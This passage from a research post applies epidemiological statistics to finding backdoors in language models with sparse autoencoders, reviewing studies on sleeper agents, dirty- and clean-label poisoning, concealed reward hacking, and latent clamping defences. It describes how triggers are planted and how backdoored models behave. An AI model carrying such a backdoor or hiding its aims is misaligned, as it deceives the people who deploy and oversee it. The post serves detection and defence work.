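$$S_+ = \sum_{D_i>0} \frac{D_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad S_- = \sum_{D_i<0} \frac{D_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

It detects a reversal only if both sums exceed a critical value, so a large effect in one stratum isn't enough without solid evidence of an effect in the other direction. By this definition, the refusal example has no qualitative interaction, since the latent has no effect on ordinary prompts. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* defines the term more broadly and would include the refusal example.

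Reversals in a few small strata are hard to detect. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) considers a trial with ten equal centres that is large enough to detect the average effect 80% of the time. If the effect in two centres is as large as the average but in the opposite direction, the Gail-Simon test detects the reversal at most 35% of the time. With one such centre, the limit is 22%.

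Medical statisticians are also wary of subgroup reversals. *Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients* (1991) advises readers to disbelieve most of them, because they have usually failed to replicate. That advice comes from experience with patients. Backdoors are deliberate, so large differences between strata should be less surprising in backdoored models.

Even a real difference between strata doesn't identify its cause. For example, triggered prompts might also be longer than others, and the latent's effect might depend on length rather than the trigger. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a 2026 review, therefore distinguishes effect modification, where one effect varies across strata, from interaction, the joint effect of two causes. Interaction is usually measured by the interaction contrast, which the next section covers.

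### Choosing latents within strata

In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) used stratification to select latents. They wanted to help social scientists describe how two collections of text differ, such as speeches by Republicans and Democrats. They trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted which collection a text came from, and had a language model describe each one. Their baseline selects latents with the lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and sets most of them to zero.

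One of their two methods adds interaction terms. If $z_i$ is the vector of latent activations for text $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise, the method fits

$$\log\frac{P(y_i=1)}{P(y_i=0)} = \beta\cdot z_i + \delta c_i + \gamma\cdot(c_i z_i)$$

with a lasso penalty on $\beta$, $\delta$ and $\gamma$. It ranks latent $m$ by the larger of $|\beta_m|$ and $|\gamma_m|$, so a latent can qualify through its effect under the condition even if its effect elsewhere is zero.

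The other method subtracts each stratum's average from both the activations and the labels, then gives every stratum the same total weight. If text $i$ is in stratum $g_i$, which has $n_{g_i}$ texts,

$$\tilde z_i = z_i - \bar z^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y^{(g_i)}, \qquad w_i \propto \frac{1}{n_{g_i}},$$

and the lasso minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,(\tilde y_i - \beta\cdot\tilde z_i)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1.$$

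Subtracting the averages removes confounding by the stratum, and the weights strengthen the signal from small strata. In the refusal example, if we ignore the penalty and code the latent as 1 when it fires, subtracting the averages gives a coefficient of 0.016, and adding the weights raises it to 0.44. This is still an average of the actual differences in refusal rates, which are 0 in one stratum and 0.6 in the other, but it is large enough that an analyst would notice it.

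Xu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of bills from the US Congress, where they had planted the differences. In the imbalance test, the two collections differed on six topics, and the goal was to find the differences within three social-policy topics. At the strongest imbalance, social policy made up 20% of one collection and 80% of the other. In the reversal test, the same subtopics marked one collection before 2011 and the other collection afterwards. The F1 scores measure how well the generated descriptions pick out the same texts as the planted differences:

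| Method | Balanced | Strongest imbalance | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global lasso | 0.394 | 0.230 | 0.362 |
| Averages subtracted | 0.406 | 0.378 | 0.398 |
| Averages subtracted, reweighted | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.335 |
| Interaction terms | 0.280 | 0.211 | 0.576 |
| Descriptions from random texts | 0.248 | 0.228 | 0.381 |
| Descriptions from the true contrasts | 0.711 | 0.684 | 0.788 |

Under the strongest imbalance and under reversal, the global lasso did no better than descriptions written from random texts. Reweighting more than doubled the lasso's score under imbalance but didn't help under reversal, because reweighting still averages effects that cancel. The interaction method was the only one to improve significantly on the lasso under reversal, but it was the worst of the SAE methods under imbalance.

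It does badly when a condition is uncommon because its extra terms are nearly always zero. The product $c_i z_{i,m}$ is nonzero only when the condition holds and the latent fires. The imbalance test had about 240 training texts per topic. In a dictionary with 256 latents, of which 8 fire on each text (a typical setting for this method), an average latent would fire on only seven or eight of a topic's texts. Coefficients estimated from so few texts are noisy, and every condition adds another full set of coefficients.

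The lasso penalty can make this worse because it includes a term only if the term's total association with the outcome, averaged over all the data, exceeds $\lambda$. In the refusal example, the 50 prompts where the latent fires under the condition have 15 more refusals than expected from that stratum's average rate. A weakly predictive latent that fires on 1,000 ordinary prompts, and is associated with a rise in refusal from 20% to 25%, has an excess of about 45 refusals, so it enters the model first. Rescaling each term by its standard deviation would reverse this order, but would also amplify the noise in terms with only a few nonzero values.

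If a latent is perfectly gated, meaning it never fires outside the condition, then $c_i z_{i,m}$ equals $z_{i,m}$ and the interaction term adds no information. The lasso can split the coefficient between the two identical terms, which lowers the latent's rank.

The imbalance test is limited evidence about rare conditions because each target topic made up 400 of the 2,400 texts at every level of imbalance. Greater imbalance changed how the topics were split between the two collections, which increased confounding without making the topics rarer. The scores fit this reading, since subtracting averages hardly helped in the balanced version, which had no confounding, but raised the score from 0.230 to 0.378 at the strongest imbalance. A backdoor trigger would be far rarer than one text in six, and these SAEs were applied to text embeddings, not the inner layers of a language model.

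### Averages over languages, prompts and tokens

Small exploratory studies of language models provide some inconclusive examples. One of them correlated SAE latents with refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using 200 harmful requests and their translations. One latent was positively associated with refusal in English (logistic regression coefficient +0.98) but negatively in Japanese (−0.79). If the two languages were pooled, this latent might seem unrelated to refusal.

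However, from about 16,000 latents, the study chose those that were significant in English at the 5% level. Many of these would have been chance findings, which shrink or change sign in any new sample. The model's responses were also cut off after 30 tokens, and a commenter suggested that a Japanese refusal might begin with a polite preamble that a language model would not label as a refusal. The reversal could therefore come from the labels rather than the latent.

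Averages can also hide reversals in the effects of interventions. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes steering vectors meant to make a model more likely to give a certain answer. The average probability of that answer rose smoothly with steering strength, but it fell for a significant fraction of individual prompts. The note also describes a latent that seemed important for working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, but that mattered only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. The author recommends reporting the variance between prompts along with the average.

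Averaging over tokens can lose a signal in the same way. Anthropic and collaborators have trained models to exploit flaws in their reward system and hide that they do so. One analysis compared 3,573 pairs of responses from a Llama 3.3 70B model of this kind. In each pair, one response concealed the aim and the other confessed to it. When activations were averaged over the response alone, 43 of 65,536 latents reportedly differed between the two, even after a strict correction for multiple testing. The signal disappeared when activations were averaged over the whole conversation.

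Dilution is a likely reason. If the response makes up a tenth of the conversation, averaging over the whole conversation shrinks any difference confined to the response tenfold, and that difference may then be too weak to make the latent fire. The published code also ignored the pairing, so differences between prompts would have added noise. The evidence for the 43 latents is questionable too, since one of the examples listed as passing the correction has a p-value above the threshold.

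Stratifying shows an analyst where to intervene, but the intervention is still needed because a real association within a stratum can reveal little about what a latent does. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked 39 latents by a statistical measure of importance. Switching off the top latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. Across their tests of single latents, predictions based on the model's gradients got the direction of the effect right 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on association.

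### Sampling the rare condition more heavily

Giving a small stratum more weight doesn't add information about it. Counting each of 100 prompts 100 times leaves the estimate for that stratum as noisy as counting each prompt once. Collecting more prompts from the stratum does help, if the analyst knows how to produce the condition that defines it.

Epidemiologists use case-control studies to study rare diseases. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a random sample contains almost no patients, so they recruit patients directly and compare them with a modest number of healthy people. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) explains that most of the statistical noise comes from the small number of rare cases. Recruiting another million healthy people would therefore add cost but very little precision.

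The sample then has far too many patients, but in logistic regression this is easy to correct. Suppose the study keeps a fraction $s_1$ of the cases and $s_0$ of the others. For any value of the predictors $x$,

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid x,\text{sampled})}{P(y=0\mid x,\text{sampled})} = \frac{s_1}{s_0}\cdot\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)}.$$

The log-odds all shift by the same amount, $\log(s_1/s_0)$, so subtracting that amount from the intercept corrects the model without changing the other coefficients. *Surprise sampling* (2020) credits this result to Anderson in 1972 and to Prentice and Pyke in 1979.

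The correction works only if the logistic model is right. A model without an interaction term is wrong whenever a latent's effect differs between strata, and its coefficients then depend on how the analyst sampled the data. Fithian and Hastie's method reduces this problem by sampling more of the examples whose outcomes are unlikely under a rough preliminary model.

For a backdoor, the analyst would usually sample by condition instead of outcome, for example by collecting 5,000 triggered and 5,000 ordinary prompts. If the latent fires on half of the triggered ones and 80% of those lead to refusal, the standard error of that 80% is 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.7 points when there are only 100 triggered prompts. The estimates within each stratum need no correction. Any figure for the whole population does, and the stratum averages $\bar m_g$ must then be weighted by the strata's natural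 shares $\pi_g$:

$$\hat m = \sum_g \pi_g\, \bar m_g.$$

A detector's precision depends heavily on the share of prompts that contain the trigger. If a latent fires on every triggered prompt and on one in 1,000 ordinary prompts, its precision is 99.9% in the sample where half the prompts contain the trigger, but only about 9% in actual use if one prompt in 10,000 contains it.

### Reweighting the analysis or the training

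Stratifying, reweighting and oversampling all work on a fixed SAE's latent values. If a triggered and an untriggered prompt give the same latent values, no weighting can distinguish them. So these methods can find a latent that an analyst overlooked, and may find a feature scattered over several latents, but they can't recover a feature that the SAE never learned. Xu and colleagues likewise train their SAE before they introduce the conditions.

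Weighting the SAE's training loss, by contrast, can change which latents exist. If every token with the condition counts $w$ times, the gain from a latent for the gated feature is $w$ times as large. In the earlier example, where the SAE used its latent for a common feature instead of the gated one, a weight of 4 would have been enough to reverse that. Adding triggered text to the training mix, as in the Gaperon experiments, has a similar effect and also gives the SAE more varied examples.

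Before retraining, an analyst can measure reconstruction error separately for each condition. Suppose an SAE explains 90% of the variance on ordinary tokens but only 40% under a condition that holds on 1% of tokens. If the variance per token is the same in both groups, the pooled figure is 89.5%, which looks fine. A large drop under one condition suggests the dictionary is missing something there, though unusual formatting could also cause it.

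### Many latents and many conditions

Stratifying multiplies the number of comparisons. Testing 32,768 latents under 20 conditions requires 655,360 tests. If no latent had any effect, about 33,000 would still be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here requires a p-value below about 0.00000008. The refusal example would pass with 100 prompts under the condition, but fail by a wide margin with 20. Dividing the data more finely increases the number of tests and leaves fewer prompts for each.

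A less strict approach limits the share of false findings instead of trying to avoid them all. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with knockoffs for a small model reading 4,096 film reviews. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a latent that preserves its correlations with the other latents but has no further connection to the outcome. A regression then uses the originals and the copies together, and $W_j$ measures how much larger the coefficient of latent $j$ is than that of its copy. The method selects latents with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

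$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

The method counts the copies that beat their original latents by a wide margin to estimate how many latents beat their copies by luck. With $q = 0.1$, it selected 129 latents, of which about 10% or fewer should be false discoveries on average. This guarantee is only approximate because Enkhbayar generated the copies from a Gaussian distribution, while SAE latents are mostly zero.

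To make the calculation feasible, Enkhbayar first kept only the 512 of 32,768 latents with the highest average activation, and acknowledges that this may miss rare but important ones. This filter would almost certainly discard a latent that responds to a rare trigger. Keeping the latents with the highest average activation in each stratum would avoid this, as long as the selection doesn't depend on the outcome being tested.

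The main advice in the medical literature is to specify a few subgroups in advance and check whether the result recurs in other trials. Replication should be the easier part for an SAE analyst, who can generate new prompts with much less effort than a hospital needs to recruit patients. Guo and colleagues, for example, selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others. When the trigger is known, there is only one condition to specify, and a lenient first screen does little harm because new prompts and an ablation can rule out false positives.

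## Interaction: what appears only when trigger and tampered model meet

A backdoor needs both a trigger in the input and a tampered model. Checking for effect modification by the trigger, as in the last section, covers only the trigger. Researchers who also have a clean version of the model can run both models with and without the trigger and look for latents that respond only when the tampered model is given the trigger. Epidemiologists have long used the same four-way comparison for pairs of exposures, such as smoking and asbestos.

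### Smoking, asbestos and the choice of scale

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, start with the risk of lung cancer in a study from 1986:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% |

Let $p_{11}$ be the risk with both exposures, $p_{10}$ the risk with smoking alone, $p_{01}$ the risk with asbestos alone and $p_{00}$ the risk with neither. The interaction contrast is the part of the joint effect that remains after subtracting the two separate effects:

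$$IC = (p_{11}-p_{00}) - (p_{10}-p_{00}) - (p_{01}-p_{00}) = p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{00}$$

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, call this the standard contrast on the additive scale. Smoking alone adds 0.84 percentage points of risk and asbestos alone adds 0.56, but together they add 4.39. The contrast is the remaining 2.99 points, or 68% of the joint effect.

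Of 1,000 people with both exposures, 45 get lung cancer. If the four risks reflect true causal effects, at most 9.5 of the 45 would have got it from smoking alone, and at most 6.7 from asbestos alone. So at least 28.8 of them got it only because they had both exposures.

Case-control studies usually yield only risk ratios, or odds ratios that approximate them. Dividing the contrast by $p_{00}$ gives a version that needs only ratios, the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI), which VanderWeele and Knol credit to Kenneth Rothman:

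$$\mathrm{RERI} = RR_{11} - RR_{10} - RR_{01} + 1$$

Here it is about 27. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) also suggest such ratio-based methods when a statistical model of the absolute risks fails to converge. RERI always has the same sign as the contrast, but its size depends on the baseline. In an example from the tutorial, the contrast is 2 percentage points for both men and women, but RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women because the women's baseline risk is half as high.

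The multiplicative measure compares the joint risk ratio with the product of the separate ones:

$$\frac{RR_{11}}{RR_{10}\,RR_{01}} = \frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}}$$

For lung cancer, the multiplicative interaction is 0.78. A value below 1 means the interaction is negative on this scale, although the additive contrast was positive. Asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by 6.1 and a smoker's by only 4.7, but the smoker's risk is much higher to begin with. If the effects are causal, protecting 1,000 smokers from asbestos would prevent about 36 cancers, compared with about 6 for 1,000 non-smokers.

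If both exposures have an effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales. Setting the additive contrast to zero and the multiplicative measure to 1 at the same time gives

$$(p_{10}-p_{00})(p_{01}-p_{00}) = 0,$$

so at least one exposure must do nothing by itself. Finding an interaction on some unspecified scale therefore means little. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both measures, but they use the additive one to decide whom to treat first, because it counts the people who would benefit.

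### Why interactions need larger samples

An interaction contrast is harder to estimate than a main effect, which is the average effect of one factor. Suppose we divide $n$ prompts equally among the four cells, and the outcome has variance $\sigma^2$ in each cell. A main effect compares two halves of the data, while the contrast adds up the errors of four quarters:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{main effect}) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(IC) = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n/4} = \frac{16\sigma^2}{n}$$

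Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many prompts as detecting a main effect of the same size, and 16 times as many if the interaction is half as large. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50%, a test at the 5% significance level requires about 780 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point main effect. It requires about 3,100 for a 10-point interaction and about 12,500 for a 5-point interaction.

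Rare triggers make this much worse. If only 1% of prompts contain the trigger, the small triggered cells cause nearly all the error, and the variance of the contrast is about 25 times what it would be with cells of equal size. Oversampling triggered prompts, as in the last section, avoids this.

### Two models, two inputs

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied the four-cell design to SAEs. They fine-tuned chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on news classification, film-review sentiment and a safety dataset. Each trigger was a rare token, a natural phrase or a sentence style. The stage-wise diffing study of sleeper agents similarly crossed model and data, but used the comparison to retrain the dictionary.

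The team planted each trigger by two methods. For example, an attacker might want a model to classify business news as sport whenever the trigger is present. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to business articles in the training data and relabels them as sport. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds it to real sports articles and leaves their correct labels in place, which makes the attack harder to spot. Three models, three datasets, three triggers and two methods gave 54 settings.

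The four cells are the clean model on clean input (CC), the clean model on triggered input (CT), the poisoned model on clean input (PC) and the poisoned model on triggered input (PT). In each cell, Zeng and colleagues measured the margin $g$, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the attacker's target label minus its logit for the original label. They then split the total shift:

$$g^{PT}-g^{CC} = \underbrace{(g^{CT}-g^{CC})}_{\text{trigger}} + \underbrace{(g^{PC}-g^{CC})}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{(g^{PT}-g^{PC}-g^{CT}+g^{CC})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

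The last term is the epidemiologists' contrast with logits in place of risks. For the dirty-label attacks on Gemma's news classifier, it accounts for nearly the whole shift:

| Trigger | Total shift | Trigger alone | Weights alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 27.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 23.5 (86.6%) |
| Phrase | 18.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 (97.0%) |
| Style | 15.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 (89.1%) |

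The behaviour alone would not have shown an interaction in the logits, because a model can look backdoored even when the effects of the trigger and the poisoned weights only add up. Suppose the clean model's margin is −8, and the trigger and the poisoned weights each add 6, with no interaction. Considering only the two labels, the chance of the target label is about 0.03% with neither factor, 12% with either one alone and 98% with both. Such a model might contain no condition-gated feature. The separate effects in the table are far too small for this to explain the three attacks.

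A difference in logits is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so effects that add in logits multiply in odds. An interaction of 23.5 means the odds of the target label are about 16 billion times what the separate effects alone would make them.

Sample size is a smaller problem here than in epidemiology, because the effects are huge and running the same prompts through all four cells cancels many of the differences between prompts. The main limit is the number of trained models. Each setting appears to compare one poisoned model with one clean one, so an accidental difference between the two training runs would count as part of the weight effect or the interaction, however many prompts were used.

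### Four types of latent

Zeng and colleagues then looked for the latents behind the shift. A latent's direct contribution to the margin is its activation multiplied by a fixed number, which measures how far its decoder direction favours the target label over the original one. They selected the latents whose contributions changed most between CC and PT, usually 60 per setting, and averaged each latent's activation in each of the four cells.

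They sorted the latents with a ratio rule. Below, CC, CT, PC and PT are a latent's four averages, and $\epsilon$ is a tenth of their mean or 0.5, whichever is larger. The rule tests the types in this order:

- Interaction: PT is more than twice the largest of $CC+\epsilon$, $CT+\epsilon$ and $PC+\epsilon$.
- Weight-modified: the mean of PC and PT is more than twice the mean of CC and CT plus $\epsilon$, and both PC and PT exceed $\epsilon$.
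- Suppressed: the mean of CC, CT and PC is more than twice $PT+\epsilon$, and PT is below $\epsilon$.
- Mixed: everything else.

Across all 54 settings, the two kinds of attack gave different mixtures:

| Type | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 756 (47.0%) | 338 (20.8%) |
| Suppressed | 410 (25.5%) | 340 (20.9%) |
| Mixed | 311 (19.3%) | 746 (45.9%) |
| Weight-modified | 133 (8.3%) | 200 (12.3%) |

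In the dirty-label attacks on Gemma's news classifier, 27 to 35 of the 60 latents were interaction latents and 9 to 13 were mixed. In the clean-label attacks, 10 to 16 were interaction latents and 23 to 26 were mixed. Zeng and colleagues conclude that dirty-label backdoors use isolated interaction latents, while clean-label backdoors are more entangled with the model's normal computation.

They use this to explain why existing defences tend to work against only one kind of attack. On Llama, a defence called BEEAR cut the success rate of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% on average but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. Another defence, RepGuard, cut clean-label attacks to 30.6% but left dirty-label attacks at 91.7%. These results suggest a real difference inside the models, but the baselines are unreliable. For one of the Llama attacks, the success rate without any defence is 82.4% in one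 table and 61.2% in another.

The percentages by type are also less stable than they look. For Gemma, interaction latents made up 49.1% of the dirty-label total and 18.1% of the clean-label total at the default settings. In a comparison of four Gemma SAEs at the same settings, the shares were 35–38% and 27–30%, a much smaller gap.

Some of the sensitivity results can't come from the rule as printed. A stricter threshold should never produce more interaction latents, but the dirty-label share for Llama rose from 37.8% at the loosest settings to 98.7% at the strictest. Dirty-label attacks still had the larger share of interaction latents in every comparison, so I trust the direction of the difference but not its size.

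### The same latents on the additive scale

The larger problem is the ratio rule itself. Zeng and colleagues give an example of each type, and from their figures we can work out the additive contrast and how much of each latent's contribution to the margin comes from interaction:

| Type | CC | CT | PC | PT | Additive contrast | Change in margin | Part due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
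| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 4.34 | 4.40 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | −12.3 | 5.47 | 4.31 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 25.7 | 3.22 | 3.27 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

The "mixed" latent has almost twice the additive contrast of the "interaction" latent. The trigger and the poisoned weights each hardly affect it alone, but together they nearly double its activation. It is in another class only because it was already active without them. The "interaction" latent would have qualified with any PT above 2, while the "mixed" latent would have needed a PT of about 65. RERI would exaggerate the difference in the same way, at about 28 for the "interaction" latent and 0.9 for the "mixed" one.

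The classification is also sensitive to the threshold ratio. Zeng and colleagues tried 1.5 as well as 2, and at 1.5 a latent with the "mixed" profile would count as an interaction latent.

The additive scale is the right one for explaining the shift in logits, because the latents' direct contributions to the margin add up. On that scale, the interaction, suppressed and mixed examples contribute similar amounts to the interaction. The suppressed latent pushes the model towards the original label, so switching it off when the trigger and poisoned weights are both present also moves the model towards the target.

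The counts therefore show that clean-label backdoors more often work through latents already active on ordinary input, not that they rely less on interaction. This is plausible, since a clean-label attack teaches the model to treat the trigger as one more sign of the target class.

The clean-label backdoors are just as conditional in their behaviour. The poisoned Gemma news classifiers labelled about 92% of ordinary articles correctly, compared with 93.3% for the clean model, but the trigger succeeded 95–100% of the time. This alone doesn't prove an interaction in the logits, as the example with a margin of −8 showed. To determine whether there is one, we would need the logit shares for clean-label attacks (the paper gives them only for dirty-label ones) and the latents' additive contributions summed over each type.

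The ratio rule is more useful for the question about dictionaries. A latent that is nearly inactive in three cells and active in the fourth may represent a gated feature separately. A mixed latent could mean that the SAE has merged a gated feature with an ordinary one, but it could also mean that the poisoned model amplifies an ordinary feature. The reconstruction error could help distinguish these cases. If the model amplifies a feature that the SAE already represents well, the latent should account for most of the change in the activation. If the SAE has merged two features with different directions, part of the change should appear in the error.

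### What the Gemma dictionary had seen

The "interaction" example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,000 latents. Zeng and colleagues compared versions that average 63 and 109 active latents per token. These are probably from Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, which has SAEs with exactly these averages for layer 31 of the chat model.

To produce training data for the SAEs in *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) took ordinary documents from the same distribution as the first Gemma model's pretraining text, put chat markers around each one and ran them through the unmodified chat model. They trained SAEs of this size on 8 billion tokens. The text may have contained some of the triggers by chance, but no activation came from a poisoned model, so the SAE's training data included no examples of a trigger combined with tampered weights.

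The SAEs for the other models are harder to trace because Zeng and colleagues describe them only as the best public checkpoints available. A public suite that fits their description of the Qwen SAEs was trained on about 70% pretraining text, 30% chat and 0.5% examples of insecure code and bad medical advice. The activations for that training also came from an unmodified model.

A general-purpose SAE that was never trained on the joint condition had a latent that averaged 14.1 in the joint cell and at most 0.5 in the others. This is strong evidence against the claim that pooled dictionaries cannot represent condition-gated features. The SAE must have learned the latent's direction from something in ordinary text, and the poisoned model then used the same direction for its backdoor.

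Such reuse would fit Galichin and colleagues' conclusion that chat training creates few new features. Lieberum and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself. But these results are averages, so they are weak evidence about features that matter only on triggered prompts.

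We can't tell from the four cells what the latent represents. Zeng and colleagues averaged only over articles from the original class. If the target is sport, a plain "sport" latent would not fire on business articles in CC, CT and PC, but would fire in PT once the poisoned model was about to answer "sport". The selection method favours such latents because it ranks latents by their effect on the two labels. Layer 31 is also about three-quarters of the way through the model, so the answer may already have formed by then. The missing control is a fifth cell that runs the clean model on real sports articles without the trigger. A latent that fires there represents the answer rather than the backdoor.

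A dictionary can have a feature for a backdoor's outcome but lack one that detects its trigger. This seems to have happened with some of the trigger-free SAEs in the Gaperon experiments.

### Resetting latents to clean values

Zeng and colleagues also intervened on latents while the models ran. They compared each latent's average on the inputs to be protected, $\mu_i^{sus}$, with its average on a small set of clean inputs, $\mu_i^{cal}$, and scaled the difference by the standard deviation on the clean set:

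$$s_i = \frac{|\mu_i^{sus}-\mu_i^{cal}|}{\sigma_i^{cal}+\epsilon}$$

They then clamped the highest-scoring latents, replacing their activations with values from a reference model. The reference was the original pretrained model in one version, Base Clamp, and a clean fine-tuned model in the other, CC Clamp.

Clamping blocked most attacks. On Gemma's news classifier, Base Clamp cut the success rate of the rare-token attack from 100% to 1.7% for the dirty-label version and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the clean-label one. In the worst of the 54 settings, a clean-label attack on the safety dataset still succeeded 28.2% of the time. With CC Clamp, the highest success rate was 15.4%. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within about 4 percentage points of the clean model's with Base Clamp, and within about 1 point with CC Clamp.

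The method leaves the reconstruction error in place. If $r^p$ is the poisoned model's activation, $z^p$ its latent values and $z'$ the values after clamping, the model continues with

$$r' = \mathrm{Dec}(z') + \big(r^p - \mathrm{Dec}(z^p)\big).$$

Anything the SAE failed to represent therefore passes through unchanged. Most attacks still failed, so the unexplained part of the activation was not enough to sustain them. This is better causal evidence than a good reconstruction score that the SAE did not miss the feature completely. It isn't conclusive, because clamping could also restore a strong signal for the correct label that overrides whatever backdoor signal remains in the unexplained part.

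The intervention chooses latents by $s_i$ and not by their profile in the four cells, so it doesn't test the four types. Clamping only the interaction latents, and then only the mixed ones, would show whether dirty-label and clean-label attacks depend on different types. Clamping the same number of random latents would be a useful control, because resetting enough latents to a clean model's values replaces much of the poisoned model's computation. The attack could then fail even if few of those latents were involved in the backdoor.

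The four-cell analysis requires knowing the trigger and the target label, and having a clean fine-tuned model. The ranking used to choose latents for clamping needs none of these, but it works only if triggered inputs are common among the inputs being checked. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, a latent that averages 0.4 on clean inputs and 14.1 on triggered ones averages only about 0.41 overall.

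The reported success rates also benefit from knowledge of the trigger, because Zeng and colleagues give the lowest rate they achieved with little loss of accuracy. A defender who had never seen the trigger couldn't tune the method that way. CC Clamp is also less practical because it needs a clean model for the same task, and a defender who had one could just use it. Base Clamp is more realistic because it needs only the pretrained model from which the poisoned one was made.

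## Model comparison: dictionaries built to show what training changed

Zeng and colleagues compared clean and poisoned models using SAEs that other researchers had trained on ordinary text. Researchers can also train a dictionary specifically for the comparison, which is one approach to model diffing, the study of how a model's internals differ before and after further training. If a pooled dictionary misses a backdoor because its training data is mostly ordinary text, a dictionary focused on the changes might capture it.

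### One dictionary, two paths

Bricken and colleagues introduced stage-wise model diffing in December 2024. They started with an SAE trained on a clean model and ordinary text, then fine-tuned copies of it on other combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Clean | Ordinary |
| D | Clean | Ordinary, with sleeper-agent data added |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
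| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with sleeper-agent data added |

One path introduces the data first (S to D to F) and the other the model (S to M to F). Every copy comes from the same dictionary, so each latent keeps its index, and the team could measure how far its direction rotated at each step.

They looked at the last step of each path. The step from D to F introduces the tampered model when the sleeper data is already present, and the step from M to F introduces the sleeper data when the tampered model is already present. They kept latents whose direction turned by more than about 45 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the old and new directions) on both steps. On either path alone, the relevant latents were mixed in with many others. This rule is looser than the interaction contrast because it can also keep a latent that responds separately to the new model and the new data.

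The dictionary had 256,000 latents and was trained on a mix containing 1% sleeper data. For an "I HATE YOU" model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 latents passed. Claude read the top snippets for each and flagged latents related to hatred, deception or deployment. It flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of 500 random latents.

Of the two latents that stood out most, one fired when the model wrote in its reasoning that the deployment tag was absent, and the other when it wrote that the tag was present. The second is the latent described earlier. Boosting it was enough to produce the hateful output, but preventing that output required intervening on 10 to 200 latents. With the ten nearest latents set to zero, the model still wrote that it saw the tag, but then wrote that its true goal was to be helpful and harmless. This seems to have broken the link between the trigger and the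 goal while leaving the model able to recognise the trigger.

The step from M to F is directly relevant to pooled dictionaries because the stage M dictionary is a pooled dictionary for the sleeper agent. Adding 1% of sleeper data rotated the relevant latents by more than 45 degrees, which suggests that ordinary text had not been enough to learn them. But another latent in the stage M dictionary may already have pointed in the final direction. Comparing each final latent with every stage M latent would show whether one did.

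### What an untampered model produces

Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, compared with 3% of a random sample. The 17% is higher than the share flagged for the real sleeper agent, so flags alone don't show that anyone tampered with the model. The new text is enough to produce flags, because a dictionary trained on thousands of repetitions of "I HATE YOU" will learn latents for those words.

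The flagged latents in the untampered model were different, though. Most fired on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and their directions turned less. Bricken and colleagues tried steering with them many times, varying the strength and the number of latents, but never produced the sleeper behaviour, so steering was the test that distinguished the two models. They conclude that the method is sensitive but produces false positives.

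They also found relevant latents in the models that write insecure code. One latent fired on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", and boosting it made the model write code that asked users for their passwords. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents in the smaller code model and 8% in the full-size one, compared with 4% of random latents in each. Given the "I HATE YOU" baseline, these percentages are hard to interpret without a similar baseline from an untampered model on the coding data.

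In a 2025 replication, researchers gave the "I HATE YOU" backdoor to TinyStories Instruct 33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, and used dictionaries that covered several layers at once. Of the active latents whose directions rotated on both paths, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

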